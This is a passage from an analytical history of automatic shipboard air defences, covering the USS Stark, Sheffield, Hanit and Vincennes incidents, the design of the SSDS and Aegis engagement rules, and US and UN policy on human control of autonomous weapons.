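The reply is weaker for Stark's gun than for Aegis, because the Phalanx program judged a contact only by how it moved. In 1987 Brindel's objection was a reasonable ground for not running the gun in automatic all day, but it did not justify leaving the gun in standby, or keeping it out of automatic once an aircraft on an attack profile had turned towards the ship.

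### Did the same thing happen to Sheffield and Hanit?

Hilger names HMS Sheffield as another warship that failed to engage. An Argentine Exocet hit the British destroyer on 4 May 1982, during the Falklands War, and killed 20 men. The Royal Navy's board of inquiry described an operations room much like Stark's. The officer responsible for air defence had left the room, and his assistant had gone to the toilet. The ship's satellite transmission blocked the receiver meant to detect an attacker's radar. Another destroyer, HMS Glasgow, broadcast a warning, but Sheffield's officers did not act on it, and nobody fired chaff.

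Sheffield had no close-in gun that the crew could have set to automatic. The crew needed a working receiver and somebody who believed the warning. Peacetime habits can't explain the failure, because the war was well under way and a British submarine had sunk the Argentine cruiser General Belgrano two days earlier. The air defence officer doubted that Argentine aircraft could reach the ship, and his doubt had much the same effect as a general expectation of peace.

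The Israeli corvette Hanit is a closer test of automatic fire, because it carried automatic defences. On 14 July 2006, two days into Israel's war with the Lebanese group Hezbollah, an anti-ship missile hit it off Beirut and killed four sailors. Hanit had Barak interceptor missiles and a Phalanx, but they were not set to engage. Press accounts of the Israeli navy's inquiry give two main reasons. The navy did not expect Hezbollah to have such a missile, and many Israeli aircraft were flying nearby, so an automatic system might have shot at them. Less of that inquiry is public than of Sharp's, so it is uncertain how much each reason mattered.

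If those accounts are right, Hanit's crew had the equipment that advocates of automatic fire want, but shared Brindel's worry about using it. The automatic mode still depended on a human decision, which people had to make earlier, when they knew less about the threat and had a strong reason to protect their own aircraft.

The second premise may also need to change, because the crews of Sheffield and Hanit had the same problem in wartime. Crews are slow to respond to an attack they have already judged unlikely, and they may leave an automatic system switched off for the same reason.

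### The exception in American policy

American policy accepts a limited form of the argument. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior Pentagon officials before development begins, and from three again before they enter service.

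The directive exempts some defensive weapons from this senior review. To qualify, a ship's system must meet all of these conditions:

- An operator supervises it.
- It selects and engages materiel targets, meaning objects rather than people.
- It provides local defence for a vessel or other platform with people aboard.
- It is for intercepting attacks that are time-critical, or that come in such numbers that they could saturate the defence.

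Phalanx in automatic mode on a crewed frigate fits this description closely. A separate clause covers the defence of remotely piloted and autonomous vessels, so the exemption does not depend on having people aboard.

The Department of Defense still requires these systems to be tested realistically. They must complete an engagement within limits of time and area that match the commander's intentions. If they cannot, they must break it off or prompt the operator for more input. Against an incoming missile, prompting the operator would usually have the same effect as breaking off. The operator must also get clear feedback on the system's status, which would have been useful on Stark, where accounts still differ over how Phalanx was set.

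The exception covers only part of the argument. Its reference to time-critical attacks reflects the point that missiles can leave too little time for a separate order. But the directive relies on a peacetime crew to supervise the weapon, rather than treating such crews as unreliable, and it does not tell a captain to switch an automatic mode on. The policy section that contains the exception does not mention Stark or any other incident.

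A 2026 proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy advocacy group, draws the line in almost the same place. The group wants Congress to require that a person have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could get waivers, and time-critical defensive systems would be exempt. Without that exemption, the rule would defeat the purpose of Phalanx, which has only five seconds to shoot at an Exocet.

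The group is sceptical of human supervision, arguing that an operator who has only moments to intervene, and who is used to trusting the machine, ends up approving whatever it does. It worries less about older systems such as Phalanx and Aegis, because they follow fixed rules and engineers can trace why they fired. A system that has learned its rules from data may fail unpredictably in unfamiliar conditions. Evidence that a rule-based gun should fire automatically would therefore not apply to the learning software Hilger recommends.

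The exception may change, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline for the update was 3 September. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the original directive in November 2012, and as of March 2026 it had last been updated in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

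CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should expand to include the software that combines sensor data and selects targets. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends a more modest tightening, because people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". For ships, "operator-supervised" is the important term because the exemption depends on it. Supervision can mean anything from an operator with a hand on the switch to one who is somewhere in the room.

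### Automatic defences and the UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* reports that they agreed on basic elements of a definition in September 2026. According to the article, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines a weapon as autonomous if, once somebody has activated it, it can select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention. The weapon does this by comparing what its sensors detect with a preset target profile. Phalanx meets the ICRC definition in automatic mode but not in manual mode.

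On 21 November that year, after five days of talks in Geneva, the treaty's review conference gave a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Most countries supported binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them, according to Swiss public broadcasting, cited in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate".

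Neither report of the outcome mentions ships' defences or Stark, but both give some indication of how Phalanx might be treated. The conference president said that the work would separate weapons that international humanitarian law prohibits from those that states may keep under regulation. Anews reports that the ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Phalanx is a gun that shoots at missiles close to its own ship, so it would most likely face restrictions rather than a ban.

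However, Phalanx can also fire at fast, low-flying aircraft, many of which have a pilot. The drafters will have to decide whether a weapon that aims at an aircraft is targeting the person inside it. Narrower firing criteria would help a navy here too, since the question would not arise for a gun that could engage only missiles.

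## What did the US Navy change, and how do automatic modes work on its ships?

The Navy changed its rules of engagement in the Gulf within four weeks of the attack on Stark. Ten years later it deployed a system that could let a ship detect a missile and fire at it without a human order. Engineers had begun work on the system's basic ideas six months before the attack, which then strengthened the case for it.

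### New orders in the Gulf

Rear Admiral Sharp's report of 12 June 1987 mentions that the rules had changed since 17 May. The copy the U.S. Navy released quotes the old rules at length but does not describe the changes, so it does not show whether captains gained more freedom to shoot or only firmer instructions to use the freedom they had.

The Navy seems more likely to have given captains firmer instructions than looser rules. Under the old rules, a captain could already fire first on evidence of hostile intent and was not supposed to absorb a first attack. Sharp found these rules sufficient. If his superiors agreed, they had little reason to loosen them and good reason to press captains to act on them. Whether that pressure went too far became an urgent question in July 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner.

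General Crist, whose command included the Middle East Force, promised that he would soon carry out three of Sharp's recommendations about the attack, and would carry out a fourth periodically. The U.S. Navy has blacked out all four, but the fourth may have been a recurring exercise or inspection. The force needed more practice. Its standing orders gave ships no way to request aircraft to track or targets to shoot at, because none were available. A crew that arrived in the Gulf out of practice would have found it hard to improve there.

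The other immediate change was that Rear Admiral Rogers and Iraq agreed on procedures to prevent another attack. The Pentagon kept these procedures secret. The debate soon spread beyond the Gulf, and in May 1988 the U.S. Naval Institute's *The Attack on the Stark* described a "fundamental questioning of the surface Navy's mission and force structure".

### Automatic defence before Stark

The American armed forces had been automating air defence since soon after the Second World War. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), Robert Work, deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, traces the effort to the Japanese kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945 and the later fear of atomic attack. He writes that in 1956 the Navy began developing a computer system to control the air defence of groups of ships.

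Anti-ship missiles made the problem more urgent. In October 1967 Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with Soviet-made Styx missiles. Whitely (*An Introduction to SSDS Concepts and Development*, 2001) presents this as the first of three attacks that shaped American ship defences, followed by those on HMS Sheffield in 1982 and Stark in 1987. He misdates Eilat's loss to 1968 in the text but gives the correct year in his timeline.

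Whitely credits Eilat and Sheffield with stimulating three weapons:

- **The Basic Point Defense Missile System** (1969) fired an adapted air-to-air missile, and an operator steered its radar by hand.
- **Phalanx** became operational in 1982, by his timeline.
- **The Rolling Airframe Missile (RAM)** entered development in 1974 and service in 1992.

The dates support only part of this claim. All three weapons were in development or service before an Exocet hit Sheffield, so that attack could have hastened their deployment but not prompted their invention. Aegis also predates the attack. Its first engineering model went aboard the test ship USS Norton Sound in 1973, according to Fandom's volunteer-written page *Aegis Combat System*.

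By 1987 the Navy already had automatic weapons, including the one on Stark, but most of its ships had no way to connect those weapons to all their sensors.

### What the Navy built afterwards

In November 1986 the US Secretary of Defense invited NATO countries to develop a ship self-defence capability together. Prengaman, Wetzlar and Bailey (2001), in *Integrated Ship Defense*, describe how engineers from six countries worked on it from 1987 to 1991. They proposed a network that would link radars, passive sensors and a short-range missile, and operate under "automated rules of engagement". The countries did not build a joint system, but the United States used the ideas in its own programme, the Quick Reaction Combat Capability (QRCC), which started in 1991.

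In June 1993 the programme's engineers demonstrated QRCC aboard the landing ship USS Whidbey Island. They combined measurements from the SPS-49 search radar, the SLQ-32 receiver, Phalanx's radars and an infrared sensor into a single picture and linked it to Phalanx and RAM.

Stark had carried all of this equipment except the infrared sensor and RAM. But its crew had to pass information between stations themselves, and they repeatedly failed to. The lookout's missile warning never reached Lieutenant Moncrief, and nobody at the Phalanx panel could act on what the search radar showed. With QRCC, computers relayed much of this information. Whatever the engineers' original motive, this change matches what went wrong on Stark more closely than anything else the Navy later built.

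The Navy developed the demonstration into the Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS). The first version, Mk 1, deployed aboard the landing ship USS Ashland on 3 October 1997 and eventually went to all twelve ships of that type. The Navy planned the larger Mk 2 for aircraft carriers and newer amphibious ships. FAS's *MK-1 Ship Self Defense System [SSDS]* describes SSDS as a way to coordinate a ship's existing sensors and weapons, and says it was intended for most classes without Aegis.

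RAM, a missile five inches across, automated a different step. The ship has to point it towards a target, but after launch the missile guides itself, using a heat-seeking sensor and a receiver that homes on the incoming missile's radar.

| Programme | What it automated | Whether its history names Stark as a cause |
|---|---|---|
| NATO studies, 1987–91 | The decision to fire, as a design on paper | No, according to Prengaman and colleagues' account |
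| QRCC demonstration, 1993 | Combining sensor data and assigning weapons | Only indirectly, as the forerunner of SSDS |
| SSDS Mk 1, 1997 | The whole sequence from detection to engagement | Yes in Whitely's account, no in Prengaman and colleagues' |
| RAM, 1992 | Guidance after launch | No; Whitely credits Eilat and Sheffield |

Whitely writes that Stark "showed the need for instant response, even though not at war". Prengaman and colleagues do not mention the ship, although their article appeared in the same journal issue. The journal's publisher, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, was the Navy's technical adviser on SSDS, so both accounts come from people close to the work. *Ship Self-Defense System Architecture* (2001), another article in that issue, traces the software design to the laboratory's experience with Navy combat systems and its NATO studies of the 1980s.

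The earlier start date suggests that the attack on Stark did not prompt the programme. The attack could still have helped the programme win support after the joint effort ended, but neither account identifies a funding decision that depended on it.

### Why the engineers wanted automatic fire

The engineers' first argument was about probability. They measured a ship's defence by its chance of stopping every missile in an attack, which they called the probability of raid annihilation. If each shot has the same chance Pₑ of stopping a missile, and the ship can take M shots at it, the chance of stopping that missile is:

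P_def = 1 − (1 − Pₑ)^M

If N missiles attack, the chance of stopping all of them is:

P_RA = (P_def)^N

If each shot has a 70 per cent chance of success, a ship that fires once at each of two missiles has a 49 per cent chance of stopping both, as calculated earlier for Phalanx. With three shots at each, it would have a 97.3 per cent chance of stopping any one missile and about a 95 per cent chance of stopping both. Prengaman and colleagues wanted a chance of about 99.5 per cent against each missile, and thought realistic weapons would typically need three attempts to reach it.

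Decoys can greatly improve a ship's defence. In the same article's example, decoys that each missile follows 90 per cent of the time would draw off both missiles 81 per cent of the time. Adding a single defensive shot with a 70 per cent chance of success raises the chance of stopping both to 94 per cent. These figures hold only if the attempts succeed or fail independently, and one bad sensor could cause several to fail together. The engineers therefore wanted several types of sensor and weapon, so that the same weather or jamming would be less likely to defeat them all.

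The engineers' second argument was that a ship might not have time to wait for a person to decide. A ship may detect a low-flying missile only 10 nautical miles away. If the missile flies at half a nautical mile per second, it arrives 20 seconds later. The engineers allowed 15 seconds for the decision, which would leave five seconds to shoot, far too little for three attempts.

This argument applies less well to Stark. An Exocet flying at 300 metres per second would take about 62 seconds to cover the same distance, leaving the crew about 47 seconds after a 15-second decision. Whitely's "instant response" therefore describes what a supersonic missile requires better than what the crew of Stark needed. But even slower missiles leave little time. *Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS)*, a training text for the sailors who operate such equipment, puts the time between detecting an anti-ship missile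 and engaging it at less than a minute.

### How an automatic engagement works

In SSDS, people make the most important decisions before a missile appears:

1. Officers choose the rules for firing, known as doctrine statements, and assign them to sectors around the ship.
2. The sensors detect an object, and the system combines their measurements into a track.
3. The system estimates how likely the track is to be real.
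4. If the estimate is too low, the system points a more precise radar at the object. In Mk 1 this is Phalanx's tracking radar.
5. The system compares the track with the rules for each weapon.
6. If the track matches, the system either recommends firing or orders the weapon to fire, depending on the setting.
7. Operators watch the engagement.

Aegis works on the same principle. It uses the doctrine statements that Montgomery described, and the captain decides whether it may fire without further permission. According to Work, the automatic mode is for large raids that would overwhelm human operators. The operators can override the system and quickly take back control, which is especially important when friendly aircraft are nearby.

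Prengaman and colleagues publish an example of an SSDS rule with separate conditions for each weapon:

| Condition | RAM | Phalanx | Decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of track | Air | Air | Air |
| Identity | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Source of the track | Radar | Radar | Any sensor |
| Invalid replies to the coded friend-or-foe signal | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimum speed | 500 knots | 500 knots | Not set |
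| Height | Not set | Not set | Not set |
| Required certainty that the track is real | Normal | Sensitive (lower) | Normal |
| Setting | Automatic | Automatic | Semi-automatic |

Operators can also limit how close an object must be due to pass, but the example leaves this blank. It authorises two RAMs.

Suppose an Exocet like the first one fired at Stark appears 10 nautical miles away, heading for a ship that uses this rule. Its speed of about 583 knots meets the minimum. The system has not identified it as friendly, and it does not give a valid reply to the friend-or-foe signal. Once enough radar detections have confirmed the track, the missile satisfies the conditions for both RAM and Phalanx. The system's response then depends on the setting.

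| Setting | What the system does | What a person must do | The example missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Displays the track | Assess it and order a weapon to fire | Keeps coming until somebody acts |
| Semi-automatic | Recommends an engagement | Approve it | Is about 14 km away after a 15-second decision |
| Automatic | Orders the weapon to fire | Nothing, unless the engagement should stop | Comes under fire as soon as a weapon is ready and in range |

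With the settings in the example rule, RAM would engage first and Phalanx would fire if the missile got through. The decoys would launch only after somebody approved them. This is curious given the attack on Stark, because chaff was the defence that could do the least harm if the crew used it by mistake. The example shows that officers can set each weapon separately, so they do not have to choose between a fully manual and a fully automatic ship.

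Whitely describes a fictional battle that closely resembles the attack on Stark. A group of amphibious ships is patrolling a gulf under highly restrictive rules of engagement when a lone aircraft leaves the normal air traffic and fires missiles. The tactical action officers, who entered their firing rules earlier that evening, engage first in semi-automatic mode, then switch to automatic for the last missiles. One landing ship survives because its SSDS launches a RAM without an order.

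In the story, automation makes up for restrictive rules of engagement, because a ship that must wait for the enemy to fire can still defend itself in the seconds that remain. But the officers in the story had entered their firing rules before the attack, whereas Stark's watch tracked the Iraqi aircraft without getting the ship's weapons ready in time. The story therefore shows what a prepared crew could do with SSDS, but not how much the system would help an unprepared one.

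### How the system avoids firing by mistake

Radar can show things that are not there. Near a coast, for example, layers of air sometimes trap radar waves close to the sea, and echoes from hundreds of miles away can appear nearby. Prengaman and colleagues warn that firing at false targets could lead a crew to stop using the automatic modes, much as Stark's SLQ-32 operator had turned off an alarm that sounded too often.

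SSDS gives each track a quality score based on how rarely its sensors would produce a false track that good:

score = log₁₀(average hours between false tracks)

If a kind of track proves false once every 24 hours, a track of that kind scores 1.38. The score can rise with each further detection and fall with each missed one. A track that scores one point higher would be false one-tenth as often.

The designers required more certainty for weapons that could do more harm. If the system may wrongly recommend an engagement once in *x* hours, it may wrongly fire Phalanx only once in 10*x* hours, and a defensive missile only once in 100*x* hours. The value of *x* is classified. If *x* were 1,000, then in continuous operation the limits would allow a false recommendation about every six weeks, a mistaken Phalanx firing about every 14 months, and a mistaken missile launch about every 11 years. Officers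 can choose a "sensitive" response when they are willing to accept more mistakes to react faster.

However, the score measures only whether an object is real. Repeated radar detections would raise a friendly fighter's score just as they would a missile's, so the system has to identify the fighter correctly to protect it.

The example rule would give such an aircraft limited protection. It does not require the system to identify a target as hostile, only to have failed to identify it as something safer. A friendly jet flying at 550 knots with a faulty transponder could therefore meet the conditions for both Phalanx and RAM. Officers could narrow the rule, but it might then exclude some missiles. Captain Brindel's objection to leaving Phalanx in automatic still applies to SSDS, although officers using it have more ways to reduce the risk.

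### Can a person really stop it?

The ability to override an automatic system helps little if the operator has no time to use it. In the engineers' example of a supersonic missile, an operator who needed 15 seconds to judge an engagement would reach a decision when the missile was five seconds away, by which time the system should already have fired. Prengaman and colleagues acknowledge that there may be "little or no time for intervention" if an automatic decision is wrong.

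Work does not think this removes human responsibility. In his view, the essential human decision is to activate the weapon, and the machine may then complete the sequence within the limits people have set. Whoever authorises its use must understand how it is likely to perform, what it will be shooting at and who else is in the area. He considers continuous supervision useful in some cases but unnecessary in others.

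Bode and Watts (2021) reach a more critical conclusion in *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of 28 air defence systems. They argue that as machines have taken over more tasks, operators have gone from actively controlling these systems to passively supervising them, which leaves people with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". They want international law to require three conditions for human control: operators must understand how the system chooses targets, understand the situation around them, and be able to question the machine's choice.

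A captain can largely satisfy the first two conditions in advance, by learning how the rules work and checking what aircraft are nearby. The third is much harder against a fast missile, because the ship may lose its chance to shoot while an operator questions each target. If the operator doesn't have time to do that, the safeguard has to come from the rules and the decision to activate them. Work's position is more practical for missile defence, but it relies heavily on officers to predict what will come near their ship.

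That burden is heavier with Aegis than with a close-in gun. An Aegis ship can shoot at distant targets and may defend other ships, so its crew must consider aircraft over a much wider area.

### Did the systems pass their tests?

Prengaman and colleagues, who developed SSDS Mk 1, report that it passed a technical evaluation at sea in April 1997 and an operational evaluation that June, after which the Navy approved full production. During the technical evaluation, trapped radar waves filled part of the picture with false echoes, but the system still took two drone targets from detection to engagement automatically.

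The operational evaluation took place aboard Ashland with a full crew, so for safety the testers used only subsonic targets. This was a fair test against missiles like the Exocet, but not against the supersonic missiles that were the engineers' strongest reason for automatic fire.

The Navy tested those defences on the retired destroyer USS Decatur, which was controlled remotely. It had chosen the ship in 1987, the year of the attack on Stark, though Whitely does not attribute the choice to the attack. In 1998 and 1999, SSDS and an improved RAM worked against supersonic targets in fully automatic mode, with nobody aboard the test ship. The improved RAM completed its own operational tests in late 1999.

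These results show that the automatic sequence worked, but not how often it would stop every missile in an attack. Prengaman and colleagues explain that live tests are too expensive and rare to measure that probability precisely. Testers therefore also measured parts of the process without firing, such as how quickly the system reacted and how often it would have engaged something harmless. The Navy assigned each class of ship a required probability of stopping a whole attack, but neither those figures nor the classes that met them appear in the published accounts.

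Congress's auditors were less satisfied with the overall programme. Three years after SSDS passed its operational evaluation, GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (July 2000) called for a comprehensive strategy to improve ships' defences against cruise missiles. It covered Phalanx, RAM, SSDS and Aegis, the main systems the Navy was relying on to protect ships from attacks like the one on Stark.

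## Did fear of another Stark contribute to the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655?

On 3 July 1988, less than fourteen months after the attack on Stark, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The captain believed the airliner was an F-14 fighter coming to attack him. The official inquiry listed the Stark attack as one of sixteen bases for his decision, so fear of another Stark very probably contributed. But fear alone does not explain why the crew mistook a climbing airliner for a descending fighter.

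Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, whose report the US Department of Defense published as *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). General Crist, who had ordered the investigation of Stark, appointed Fogarty from his own staff. Fogarty had better evidence than Rear Admiral Sharp had in the Stark inquiry, because Vincennes's computers had recorded the radar tracks and most of the crew's button presses. He could therefore compare what people remembered with what the system had shown them.

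### How Vincennes came to fire

Captain Will Rogers commanded Vincennes, an Aegis ship that had never been in combat. On the morning of 3 July the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery reported Iranian gunboats near merchant ships. Vincennes sent its helicopter to look, and at 09:45 Iranian time the helicopter's crew reported that one group of boats had fired at them. The two American ships closed in, got permission to engage, and opened fire at 10:13. According to a less censored copy of the US Department of Defense report, Vincennes entered Iranian territorial waters during the fight.

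Flight 655 took off for Dubai at 10:17, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners shared with Iranian fighters. Its route led almost directly over Vincennes. Under a standing order, the crew labelled every aircraft from Iran "unknown, assumed enemy", so an operator gave the airliner that label.

The misidentification began with IFF (identification friend or foe) equipment, which sends an aircraft a coded signal and reads its automatic reply. Airliners reply in Mode III, which military aircraft can also use, while Mode II is purely military. Flight 655 replied in Mode III throughout, but at 10:20 the identification supervisor reported a Mode II code that the ship's crew associated with Iranian F-14s. He had left his equipment set to read replies from the area around the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away from it. Atmospheric conditions were carrying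 signals unusually far that day, and Fogarty concluded that the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground.

Another operator then tagged the airliner as an F-14 on the large screen. After that, the crew's beliefs increasingly diverged from the system's data.

| Time | Distance (nautical miles) | Altitude the system recorded | What happened on Vincennes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 | 900 feet | The radar detects the airliner |
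| 10:20 | 34 | 6,160 feet | The crew identify it as an F-14 |
| 10:21 | 29 | 7,000 feet | Rogers says he will fire at 20 miles; an officer suggests that it is an airliner |
| 10:22 | 22 | 9,200 feet | An operator believes that it has begun to descend |
| 10:23 | 16 | 11,230 feet | Within the minute, Rogers starts hearing reports of a descent |
| 10:24 | 10 | 12,950 feet | The first missile leaves the ship |
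| 10:24 | 8 | 13,500 feet | The missile hits |

Rogers told Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who commanded the American task force in the Gulf, that he intended to fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. Less agreed but told him to warn the aircraft first. At about the same time an officer jumped up and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning it might be a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him.

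Meanwhile, the gunfight continued. A round had jammed in the forward gun, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring the other gun to bear, throwing books and loose equipment across the combat information center.

The pilot's silence was weak evidence that the aircraft was hostile. The ship's crew called it repeatedly on the military and international distress frequencies, but airliners did not normally listen to the military one, and Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy during the climb to monitor the other. The calls were also hard to recognise because they addressed an "unknown" or "unidentified" aircraft by its course, speed and rough position, much as Stark's had, and did not quote the IFF code that would have told the pilot he was the one in danger.

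When the aircraft reached 20 miles, Rogers held his fire because the ship had not detected an F-14's radar. The crew pointed a fire-control radar at the aircraft, which would have warned a fighter pilot, but airliners do not normally carry the receiver that detects such a radar. At about 15 miles the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer, began reporting over the command circuit that the aircraft was descending. Rogers turned the firing key at 10:24:05. He had first learned of a possible threat about three minutes and forty seconds before he decided to fire.

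Several operators later remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet. The airliner had climbed through that height more than 25 miles away, and next reached it 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell into the sea. Vincennes reported 7,800 feet and descending to headquarters that day. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* says that Admiral Crowe then told the public the aircraft had been diving outside its air corridor. Fogarty found that it had been climbing inside the corridor.

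In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families, without admitting liability.

### What Aegis did by itself

Aegis tracked the airliner, measured its altitude, queried its IFF equipment about once a minute and exchanged track data with other ships. Aegis did not decide to fire, because only the captain and the tactical action officer had authority to release weapons. The button presses recorded in the US Department of Defense report show people struggling to get the system to accept the order.

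The missile operator requested a guidance radar more than twenty times before Rogers turned the key. The system rejected each request because the anti-air warfare coordinator, who had to authorise it, had not completed his part of the sequence. The coordinator kept pressing "engage" when the system was prompting him to select a weapon. He pressed the right button three seconds after Rogers turned the key, and the missile operator's next request went through.

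Aegis had a rule that automatically labelled some aircraft as assumed enemies, but only those flying above 55,000 feet and faster than 1,150 knots. Flight 655 never exceeded 14,000 feet or about 385 knots. None of the automatic alert rules triggered during the engagement either. The Pentagon blacked out one paragraph on the settings, but the record of the launch sequence leaves no real doubt that people ordered the shot.

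One of the ship's two Phalanx guns was out of action. The other was in automatic mode with "hold fire" on, so it could not shoot until someone lifted the hold. Even without the hold, the airliner, at 13,500 feet (4.1 km), would have been far beyond the gun's effective range of about 1.5 km.

Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. This supports Commander Montgomery's point that crews can trust people too much and the machine too little. But Rogers could not have identified the type of aircraft even from accurate data. Crowe noted in his endorsement of the report that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to do that.

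An automatic rule could also have led the ship to fire on Flight 655 if it had allowed fire at anything labelled as an enemy F-14, because the crew had mistakenly given the airliner that label. The example rule for the Ship Self-Defense System would have excluded the flight, because it applied only to targets moving at 500 knots or more.

### What connects the decision to Stark?

The clearest evidence is in Fogarty's opinions. He listed sixteen considerations on which Rogers had primarily based his decision, and one of them is "The Stark incident". Elsewhere he wrote that the human factors in the captain's decision included "the thought of the Stark incident".

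Rogers's own list, which Fogarty recorded separately, gives less support. It also has sixteen items, and Stark is not among the fifteen legible ones in the version released in August 1988. The missing item could be Stark, but the Pentagon had little reason to delete it there while leaving it in twice elsewhere. Fogarty may have relied on another part of Rogers's testimony, or inferred Stark's influence himself.

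Crowe wrote in his endorsement that, as a result of the Stark attack, commanders received revised rules of engagement that "clarified their authority" to protect their ships against hostile intent. Their superiors stressed that they did not have to wait to be shot at. Every arriving ship, including Vincennes, got a briefing on the rules and on earlier incidents in the Gulf. This suggests that captains got firmer instructions rather than looser rules.

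The written rules alone can't explain why Stark held its fire and Vincennes didn't. Stark's orders already said that the Navy did not intend to absorb a first attack, and the same sentence was still in force for Vincennes. Another of Vincennes's orders, dated September 1986, eight months before the attack on Stark, warned that the most serious threat was a suicide attack by a craft that seemed to be behaving normally. That warning could make a captain suspicious even of an apparent airliner.

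| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The Navy revised its rules because of Stark | Documented in Crowe's endorsement |
| Captains heard that they need not wait for the first shot | Documented in Crowe's endorsement |
| Stark influenced Rogers's decision | Documented as Fogarty's opinion, but absent from the legible part of Rogers's list |
| Fear of punishment for inaction influenced him | A plausible inference, with no testimony in the report to support it |
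| Rogers would have held his fire if the attack on Stark had never happened | Unknown |

The inference about punishment deserves some weight because, a year earlier, the Navy had ended the careers of Captain Brindel and Lieutenant Moncrief after they failed to defend their ship. Any captain in the Gulf could see what might happen to him if he waited too long. After the Vincennes shootdown, Fogarty recommended no discipline, and Crist issued only a letter of censure to the officer advising Rogers on air defence. The Secretary of Defense had it withdrawn. This leniency came too late to affect Rogers's decision to fire, but the two cases suggested to other captains that firing wrongly was safer for a career than failing to fire.

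Brindel said that before May 1987, senior officials had used an earlier near-disaster to urge extreme restraint. If he was right, the main danger captains heard about changed after the attack on the Stark, from shooting down the wrong aircraft to waiting too long to fire.

The effect of Stark is clearest in what each crew assumed about an approaching aircraft. Stark's watch assumed that an Iraqi aircraft was harmless and waited for proof that it wasn't. On Vincennes, the crew treated the aircraft as a threat unless shown otherwise. Crowe told a news conference that Rogers never received the clear evidence he thought he needed that the aircraft had not come to join the fight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. The attack on Stark made it easier to justify presuming a threat, but so did the gunfight, recent Iranian activity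 and warnings of an attack over the 4 July holiday.

### Was the captain too aggressive?

Critics have blamed Rogers's aggressiveness, and his conduct in the surface fight partly supports them. He closed with the gunboats at high speed and followed them into Iranian waters, where the rules allowed pursuit only while a hostile force remained an imminent threat. He also fought beneath an airway, which gave him less time to deal with any aircraft that came along it.

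Rogers told investigators that he was at first prepared to disengage and changed his mind only when the boats turned towards his ships. His conduct towards the aircraft is also hard to explain by aggression alone. He had permission to fire at 20 miles if he warned the aircraft first, and his adviser wanted him to fire then, but he waited until it was about 10 miles away.

The captain of USS Sides, a frigate of Stark's class about 18 miles from Vincennes, judged that the same aircraft was no threat, even if it was an F-14. It was not heading close to his ship, F-14s had little ability to attack ships, and nobody had detected its radar. Two of his crew thought it was a regular flight for pilgrims, although the frigate's tactical action officer did not remember hearing this.

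The captain of Sides operated under the same force's rules and presumably knew what had happened to Stark, but neither made him want to shoot. However, he was not in a gunfight and the aircraft was not coming towards him, so this does not show that he would have held his fire in Rogers's place.

### Stress and expectation

Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist why the crew had reported a descent that the system never recorded. They suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people who expect an event unconsciously fit the evidence to it. Once the tactical information coordinator was convinced he was watching an attacking F-14, he may have perceived the descent he expected.

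Crist particularly blamed the air-defence adviser, an experienced officer who accepted the increasingly agitated reports of one or two petty officers without checking the altitude on the console in front of him. Crist thought the final report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it unlikely to have determined Rogers's decision to fire, given everything else that worried him.

Crist's view seems more convincing. Rogers had already delayed once because a piece of evidence was missing, which suggests he was still open to persuasion. An accurate report that the aircraft was climbing through 12,000 feet might have made him wait again.

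Fear of another Stark is compatible with this explanation, because fear can shape what people expect to see. But the report links the crew's expectations more directly to the supposed F-14 signal and the fighting that morning.

### Did the displays cause the mistake?

Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing*, a study of how software contributes to military accidents, traces the mistake to the way the Navy and its contractor, RCA, developed Aegis. The large screens in front of Rogers could not show altitude, so an operator had to read it as a number on a smaller display. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing, the operator had to compare that number with an earlier one from memory while the ship was in battle.

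Matt Jaffe, an RCA engineer who had served on ships with forerunners of Aegis, had argued in the 1970s for an indicator showing how fast altitude was changing. His managers did not include it. RCA used a "waterfall" process, in which developers settle the requirements first and users test the system near the end. Jaffe recalled that the Navy reviewed the written requirements in a single meeting of a few hours. By the time sailors could try the system, the design was difficult to change.

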